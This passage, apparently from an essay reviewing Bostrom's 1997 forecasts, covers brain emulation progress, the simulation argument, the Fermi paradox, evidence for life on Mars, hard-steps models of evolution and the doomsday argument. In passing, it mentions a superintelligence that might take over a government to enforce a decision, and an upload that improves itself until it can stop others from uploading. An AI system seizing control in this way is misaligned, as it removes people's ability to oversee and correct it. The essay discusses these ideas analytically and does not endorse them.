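| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, in 2024 |

The mouse sample contains about half a billion connections and is roughly one five-hundredth of the mouse brain. The human sample is about a millionth of the human brain. Going from mapping the worm to mapping the fly took 38 years and multiplied the number of neurons by nearly 500. Mapping the whole mouse brain would multiply it by about 500 again.

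Turning a map into a working model is harder. The worm's wiring diagram has been available for forty years, but no simulation yet does everything a worm does. The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others respond. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

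The best fly models are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues published one in 2024 that covers most of the central brain. Each neuron in it is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The only biological details are the wiring and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond in a real fly and help it feed. That is impressive for such a crude model, but it cannot learn and has no hormones and none of the memories of the fly whose brain was scanned, so it is a model of how flies feed and groom rather than an upload of a fly.

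Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle to uploading, unless an emulation needs a great deal of biological detail. The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second with simple spiking neurons, and 10^22 with detailed electrical behaviour. Supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022 but are still thousands of times too slow for the higher one.

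Bostrom had given another estimate in his 2005 postscript, based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project that planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail at 22.8 trillion operations a second. He scaled this up to about 2×10^19 for a whole brain. With the 10^11 neurons he used elsewhere in the paper, the result should have been about 2×10^20, ten times higher. He expected that success would give hard evidence of an upper limit on the computing power human intelligence needs. Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015, but it ended in 2024 without simulating a whole brain.

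In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey that asked 312 neuroscientists when whole brain emulation would become possible. The median answers were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Bostrom's book had suggested that the technologies for human emulation might be ready "very roughly" by the middle of this century.

Bostrom was right, though, that AI would probably reach human-level intelligence before uploading did. The question was contested at the time. When he and Müller asked experts which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level machines, 46% of those from conferences on general AI included whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did. Bostrom also expected attempts at emulation to lead to AI that borrowed techniques from the brain, which did not happen.

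Bostrom was not sure that uploading first would be safer. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), he responded to the hope that uploads would have human values by saying that humans are often not very nice and that a crude copy might lose the values while keeping the useful skills. A second dangerous transition, from uploads to AI, might also follow. In 2002 he had imagined a single upload improving itself until it could stop everyone else from uploading.

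### Does philosophy decide who uploads?

The essay's most original claim about uploading was that philosophers might come to agree on whether a person survives it, and that their answer would help predict who uploads. Bostrom reasoned similarly about machine consciousness, arguing that people who think computers can't be conscious will be less willing to let them replace humanity.

So far philosophers have not agreed on either question. In two large PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. In 2009, 36% thought the person survives and 31% thought the person dies. In 2020 the figures were 35% and 40%. The samples differed, so the increase from 31% to 40% may not mean much, but the results show no sign of convergence. Only the 2020 survey covered uploading,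 and there 27% chose survival and 54% chose death.

Bostrom also reported that most people who had considered the matter thought a superintelligence would probably be conscious, at least if its structure resembled a brain's. In 2020, 39% of philosophers, short of a majority, accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it or leaned against it. None of this refutes Bostrom, because eleven years is a short time in philosophy and he was thinking about much longer periods. But it does mean that nobody can use the convergence to predict anything yet.

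Public opinion casts more doubt on the other half of the claim. Bostrom assumed that belief in machine consciousness would make people more willing to accept such machines as successors. In surveys of American adults that the Sentience Institute, a research group, ran in 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 69% wanted a ban on creating it. These answers suggest that the belief could just as easily make people want to stop such machines from being created. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that attitudes to uploading were related to factors other than theories of personal identity. People who were easily disgusted were more likely to condemn it, and people who knew a lot of science fiction were more likely to approve.

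Bostrom's later work raises a further problem. In 2002 he pointed out that uploads could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources. He and Carl Shulman developed the point in a 2021 paper on digital minds, whose numbers could grow as fast as people can build computers to run them. If 95% of people refused to upload because they thought it would kill them, the other 5% could still copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. The majority's beliefs would then affect how the change begins, and perhaps whether governments allow it, but would not determine who lives in the future.

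Philosophers still disagree about whether minds can run on many kinds of physical system. In a 2022 paper of tentative propositions about digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman took the view that they can, and discussed how society should prepare for such minds.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom seems to have reversed his view of the idea that our universe might be a simulation on somebody else's computer. In the 1997 essay he called the whole discussion "very wild speculation". He considered why anyone would run such a simulation and wrote, "I don't know of any good reason", before suggesting curiosity, art or a belief that a universe like ours is valuable in itself. By 2002 he was listing the shutdown of our simulation as the third most likely way for intelligent life to end suddenly. His 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" became his most famous work before *Superintelligence*.

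The argument concerns detailed simulations of a civilisation's own ancestors, with conscious people in them. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to be able to run such simulations, *q* the fraction of those that choose to, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of all people with our kind of experience who are simulated is *pqN* ÷ (*pqN* + 1). If one civilisation in ten survives that long, one in a hundred of those chooses to run simulations, and each of these runs a million, then *pqN* is 1,000 and 99.9% of such people are simulated.

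Because *N* could be enormous, the result is close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is close to zero. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost none of the survivors run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. He suggested spreading belief roughly evenly among the three.

This makes the reversal smaller than it looks. If there is no good reason to simulate a world like ours, *q* is close to zero and the second possibility is true, so the 1997 remark is still one of the three options. Bostrom had missed how little motive the argument needs, since a few enthusiasts with very large computers would be enough. But the essay already used the other main ingredient, which is to treat us as a random sample from everyone who might exist. It argued that if simulators ran every possible world, people would almost certainly find themselves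 in a messier one than ours, with tables flying into the air for no reason.

The argument also assumes that a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious. Anyone who rejects this assumption can reject the third possibility without considering the other two.

### Scoring the Technology Postulate

The essay combines most of these technologies in one forecast, the Technology Postulate, which is that "several" of six advances will be feasible within 70 years if civilisation lasts. The six are superhuman intelligence, permanent happiness, lifespans with no upper limit, uploading, the first steps in colonising the galaxy, and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Bostrom called the postulate "obviously testable" because anyone could wait 70 years and check.

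The prediction's deadline is 2067 or 2068, and by December 2026 none of the six developments was clearly feasible. Superhuman intelligence is by far the closest. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122 in the summer of 1997, a few months after the essay went online. If the neuroscientists' median estimate is right, uploading a human will become feasible more than half a century after the deadline.

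The test is less obvious than Bostrom thought. "Several" could mean three or more or, for some people, two. "Feasible" is vaguer, because it sets no limit on cost. He wrote in *What Is Transhumanism?* that space colonisation was already "technologically feasible but prohibitively expensive". By that standard, one of the six was arguably nearly met when he published the forecast. The 1998 version is looser still, covering ten items "or other changes that are equally profound". The ten include the Internet, which already existed, and the extinction of intelligent life.

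The six are not independent either, and the Postulate is mostly a second forecast of superintelligence with a later deadline. If superintelligence arrives by the late 2030s, as the essay also forecasts, the Postulate will probably come true, because superintelligence will have nearly thirty years to help with the rest. Without it, it is hard to see how several of the others would be achieved.

Bostrom later proposed a version without a deadline, the "Technological Completion Conjecture," in *The Future of Humanity*. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. This may well be true, but because it has no deadline, no one will ever be able to show that it is wrong.

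## The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and life on Mars

In August 1996, eight months before Bostrom put his essay online, NASA scientists announced that they had found possible traces of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars. Bostrom agreed that finding life on a second planet would be thrilling. He argued that if Martian life had started independently of ours, at least one of four plausible beliefs about life and civilisations would almost certainly be false.

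### The four assumptions

The argument uses the idea of the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter may be behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever gets started, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours hardly ever last long enough to leave home. Bostrom listed four assumptions that together leave no room for a filter after the origin of life:

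1. Once a planet has simple life, there is a significant probability that it will produce a civilisation with technology like ours.
2. If such a civilisation prospers for another few hundred years or so, it will probably become able to build von Neumann probes.
3. It can then colonise space cheaply, at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant probability that it will choose to.
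4. If a wave of colonisation passed the Earth, we would notice.

He thought an independent origin of life on Mars would make it more than 99% likely that at least one of these was false. He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. He put the number of habitable planets in our galaxy at about 10^10. If one in ten has life, that makes a billion planets with life. "Significant" is vague, so suppose that only 1% of them produce a civilisation, 1% of those civilisations build probes and 1% of those send them out. That still leaves 1,000 colonising civilisations, and if the planets develop independently, the chance of having none is e^−1000. For an empty galaxy to have even a 1% chance, the product of the three percentages would have to be less than about five in a billion.

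Bostrom uses the same large numbers to defend the colonisation assumption. Carl Sagan and William Newman had suggested that civilisations might avoid self-replicating machines for fear that the machines would mutate and turn on their makers. Bostrom replied that engineers could build in enough redundancy to make such mutations very rare. His better answer was that only one civilisation among billions needs to launch a probe.

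### What life on Mars would show

The argument also depends on life being common, and a separate origin of life on Mars would be evidence that it is. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that life starts on a habitable planet with probability 10^−10 or with probability 0.1. A separate origin on Mars would be a billion times more probable under the second hypothesis, so finding one would reduce the probability of the first to about one in a billion.

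The result does not depend much on those two numbers. Suppose someone does not know even the order of magnitude of the probability that life starts on a habitable planet, and spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from some minute probability up to 1. After learning that life started independently on a neighbouring planet, that person should be 99% sure that it starts on more than one habitable planet in a hundred.

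Neither calculation counts life on Earth as evidence, because people can only find themselves on a planet where life began. Whitmire disputes this. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains that he thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it happened, in which case our existence would be evidence that life starts easily. But Bostrom's essay counts some 10^20 habitable planets in the visible universe. Even if the chance of life starting on each were 10^−10, it would start on billions of them, and anyone who evolved there could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that life starts easily.

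Whether Martian life arose independently matters much more. Rocks travel between Mars and Earth, and tests on the 1996 meteorite suggest that its interior stayed cool enough on the journey for microbes to survive. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, called it "very plausible" that our earliest ancestors arose on Mars. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on one planet would have seeded the other. The probability of Martian life, whatever its origin, would then be about 10% if life rarely starts and 19% if it starts easily. Finding it would leave about a one in three chance that life is extremely rare, instead of one in a billion.

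Biologists would therefore need to examine how the Martian organisms worked. A genetic system quite different from ours would point to a separate origin, while a close match would suggest a shared one. Fossils might not preserve enough evidence to tell which.

Mars and Earth also formed around the same star from similar material, so two origins of life here might mean only that our solar system is unusually favourable to it. This possibility weakens the inference to the rest of the galaxy but seems unlikely to reverse it.

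### The evidence since 1997

The meteorite, ALH84001, contained organic molecules, magnetite crystals like those that some bacteria make, and shapes resembling tiny fossils. Researchers later made similar crystals by heating iron-rich carbonate. In 2022 Andrew Steele and colleagues concluded that reactions between water and rock on early Mars had produced the organic molecules. Few scientists now treat the meteorite as good evidence of life. Bostrom had noted the doubts by the September 1998 version of the essay. He also correctly forecast that an answer would probably have to wait for new missions, and that wait has lasted 28 years so far.

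The best candidate now is a rock named Cheyava Falls, which NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024 in an ancient river valley. It is a mudstone containing organic carbon and small spots with the iron minerals vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes often produce these minerals when they feed on organic matter in mud. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues described the rock in *Nature* in September 2025 and called it a "potential biosignature". Some non-biological processes that make these minerals need high temperatures, and there is no sign that the rock was ever that hot. But other non-biological processes may make them at lower temperatures.

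Settling the question probably requires studying the sample in laboratories on Earth, but it is still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress withdrew support from NASA's existing plan to fetch it, after the estimated cost reached as much as $11 billion. China plans to launch a sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028, but to a different site. Even if the spots in Cheyava Falls are biological, they may not reveal whether Martian life was related to ours.

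Astronomers have made better progress in counting planets. In 1997 they knew of only a handful around Sun-like stars, all of them probably giants. In 2020 Steve Bryson and colleagues estimated from Kepler space telescope data that each Sun-like star has, on average, between 0.37 and 0.60 rocky planets at a distance where water could be liquid, with wide margins of error. That implies roughly two billion such planets in our galaxy. Including those around red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and far more numerous stars, could take the total past ten billion, though these planets may be less suitable for life. The essay's 10^10 was therefore a good estimate, and an error of a factor of ten would hardly matter to an argument about such large numbers.

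Bostrom also took encouragement from microbes that live deep underground and around hot vents on the sea floor. These microbes show that life can survive in more places than biologists once thought, but they are poor evidence about how easily life starts.

### From apes to people

If life is common, the silence must be due to a later stage. Bostrom looked first at evolution, arguing that the step from humanoid apes to civilised humans must have been easy because it took only about two million years. He called this a promising way to rule out the whole Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years, as the likely place for the main part of the filter.

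The standard way to test this is Carter's model of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that its expected wait is far longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter compares it to trying to throw two sixes in a row in only a dozen throws. Most planets never complete a series of such steps. On the few that do, the steps are scattered at random across the habitable period, however improbable each one was.

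The chance that a given gap takes up no more than a fraction *x* of the period is then 1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*. The first gap is longer than *x* only if all *n* points fall beyond *x*, which has probability (1 − *x*)^*n*, and the other gaps have the same distribution. The table applies the formula to a window of five billion years.

| Number of hard steps | Chance that a given gap is 2 million years or less | Chance that it is 540 million years or less |
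|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 44% |
| 9 | 0.36% | 64% |

If becoming human had been a hard step, it would have been very unlikely to happen within two million years of the first humanoid apes. This supports Bostrom's narrower claim. His wider conclusion does not follow, because with five hard steps the average gap is about 830 million years, and a gap of 540 million years or less is common. A hard step could easily lie between the first animals and the first apes.

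*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes that Carter's original candidates for hard steps included "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". In 2007 Carter still counted our civilisation as the last hard step, some 600 million years after the first animals. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) also included language and intelligence among the transitions that may have been extremely improbable, and suggested that human language might have needed a rare combination of genetic changes. If those changes all came after the first humanoid apes, the two-million-year gap makes it less likely that they were so improbable.

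Bostrom's argument also has a gap. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish steps that evolution can attempt repeatedly from "try-once" steps, where failure is permanent. If humanoid apes usually die out within a few million years, any that become civilised will have done so quickly, however low their odds were. The model in the table does not cover that case.

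Bostrom handled a different complication well when he pointed out that the burst of animal evolution at the start of the Phanerozoic may have had to wait for oxygen, which minerals and volcanic gases kept removing. A long delay would then show only that the air had too little oxygen. Mills, Macalady and colleagues developed this kind of explanation into a full alternative in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They estimate that people need more than half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long-term, and that the air has reliably held that much for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. On their view, humans evolved fairly soon after it became possible.

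They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Earlier attempts may have left no trace, or the first success may have crowded out the rest. For example, plants and algae descend from cells that captured photosynthetic bacteria over a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we wouldn't know about this second case.

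Mills and colleagues propose a test of the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. If they are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Hanson objected in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that they leave too much unexplained. The major steps are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals similar to the billion years or so that complex life has left on Earth, as the hard-steps model predicts. But five events are a small sample, and some researchers use even spacing to decide which events count.

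Hanson's other, more troubling objection is that if no step leading to us was hard, something else must explain why the universe looks empty, and it may still be ahead of us. An optimistic account of evolution could therefore imply worse prospects for humanity.

### Hoping to find nothing

Bostrom (2008) concluded in *Where Are They?* that people should hope Mars is sterile. Life that arose there independently would rule out one place in our past where the filter might be, making it more likely that the filter is still to come. More complex life would be worse news. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) reports that he also hoped the Curiosity rover would find no signs of life.

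The logic is sound, but finding Mars barren should reassure us much less than finding life there should worry us. In the earlier example, Mars would be barren 90% of the time even if life starts easily, so finding it barren would raise the probability that life is extremely rare from 50% to only about 53%.

By 2008 Bostrom had softened his argument about apes, calling the last step to *Homo sapiens* a "relatively weak candidate" for the filter. He still relied on something like his wider claim when he wrote that fossils of a vertebrate-like animal on Mars would make it very probable that most of the filter lies ahead. But such fossils would not show whether the last 500 million years or so of our own evolution were easy, and that is long enough to contain a hard step.

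He also argued that a future filter would have to destroy nearly every advanced civilisation. Asteroids and volcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that almost all civilisations discover and that destroys nearly all of them. In 1997 he had suggested that strong nanotechnology might be one.

### Is the silence surprising?

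Three of Bostrom's colleagues later argued that there is no paradox to explain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attributed the apparent paradox to the habit of multiplying single best guesses. In their example, the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But if each factor varies over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies offset the many with few or no civilisations.

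"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018) allows for enormous uncertainty about how life begins. Before taking account of the lack of any sign of other civilisations, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raises these to between 53% and 99.6%, and between 39% and 85%, depending on what one thinks astronomers have ruled out. The lack of any sign mostly lowers the estimate of how often life starts and hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, so it is only weak evidence that ours will not last long.

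This fits the essay better than it may seem. Bostrom had written that the origin of life might account for the silence if the Martian evidence proved illusory. The conclusion of Sandberg and colleagues depends on not knowing how easily life starts, which we would learn from discovering an independent origin on Mars. They say their reassurance about our survival might no longer hold if uncertainty about the steps already behind us shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude.

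Hanson and colleagues think the universe contains other civilisations. They start from another puzzle, that humans seem to have arrived early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. They explain our early arrival by arguing that "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

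In this model, we do not see loud civilisations because they expand at close to the speed of light, so their colonists arrive soon after their light does. Expansion at a tenth of light speed, Bostrom's example, would give much more warning. The model keeps his assumptions that civilisations can expand and that we would notice if they did, but it makes loud civilisations extremely rare. Hanson estimates roughly one per million galaxies. The model also depends on hard steps, and if Mills and colleagues are right to question these, the puzzle it solves may not exist.

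Some astronomical evidence supports the assumption that we would notice. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. Such a survey could miss a civilisation that used less. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without giving off much visible energy, and favours looking for small artefacts as well. In 1997 Bostrom accepted that colonisers could probably hide if they wanted to, but he did not think they were especially likely to want to.

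### Would every civilisation decide alike?

Bostrom also considered a less grim explanation, in which civilisations survive but choose not to colonise. This is hard to believe if their members disagree as people ordinarily do, since one dissenter could fill the galaxy. His answer was the strong convergence hypothesis, that all sufficiently advanced civilisations come to make the same decisions. If there is a sound reason not to colonise, every superintelligence might discover it, and then either persuade its government or take over. Even a superintelligence created after colonisers had left might design faster ships and catch up with them.

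His later orthogonality thesis makes this much less plausible. If a superintelligence can have almost any final goal, an argument that persuades one may not persuade another. He also claims that resources are useful for almost any goal, which suggests that superintelligences would be more likely to agree on expanding than on staying at home.

Bostrom returned to a version of convergence in "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024). The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever beings have the most influence on the largest scale, such as the superintelligences of other civilisations or the builders of a simulation that contains us. He suggested that their preferences and agreements might form a set of norms, and that we have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect them. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because beings with different goals can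 still gain by following common rules. But such rules would explain the silence only if they forbade visible expansion, and they might just as well divide the galaxies among those who want them.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also suggests that humanity may end early, but it uses only our place in the order of births. Five years after calling it inconclusive, Bostrom (2008) wrote in *The doomsday argument* that nobody had found a "simple or trivial flaw" in it despite much scrutiny. In a footnote to the 1997 essay, he noted that even if the argument is sound, its result depends on who counts as one of us. If the count leaves out intelligent machines descended from our civilisation, "doomsday" might mean only that they replace us.
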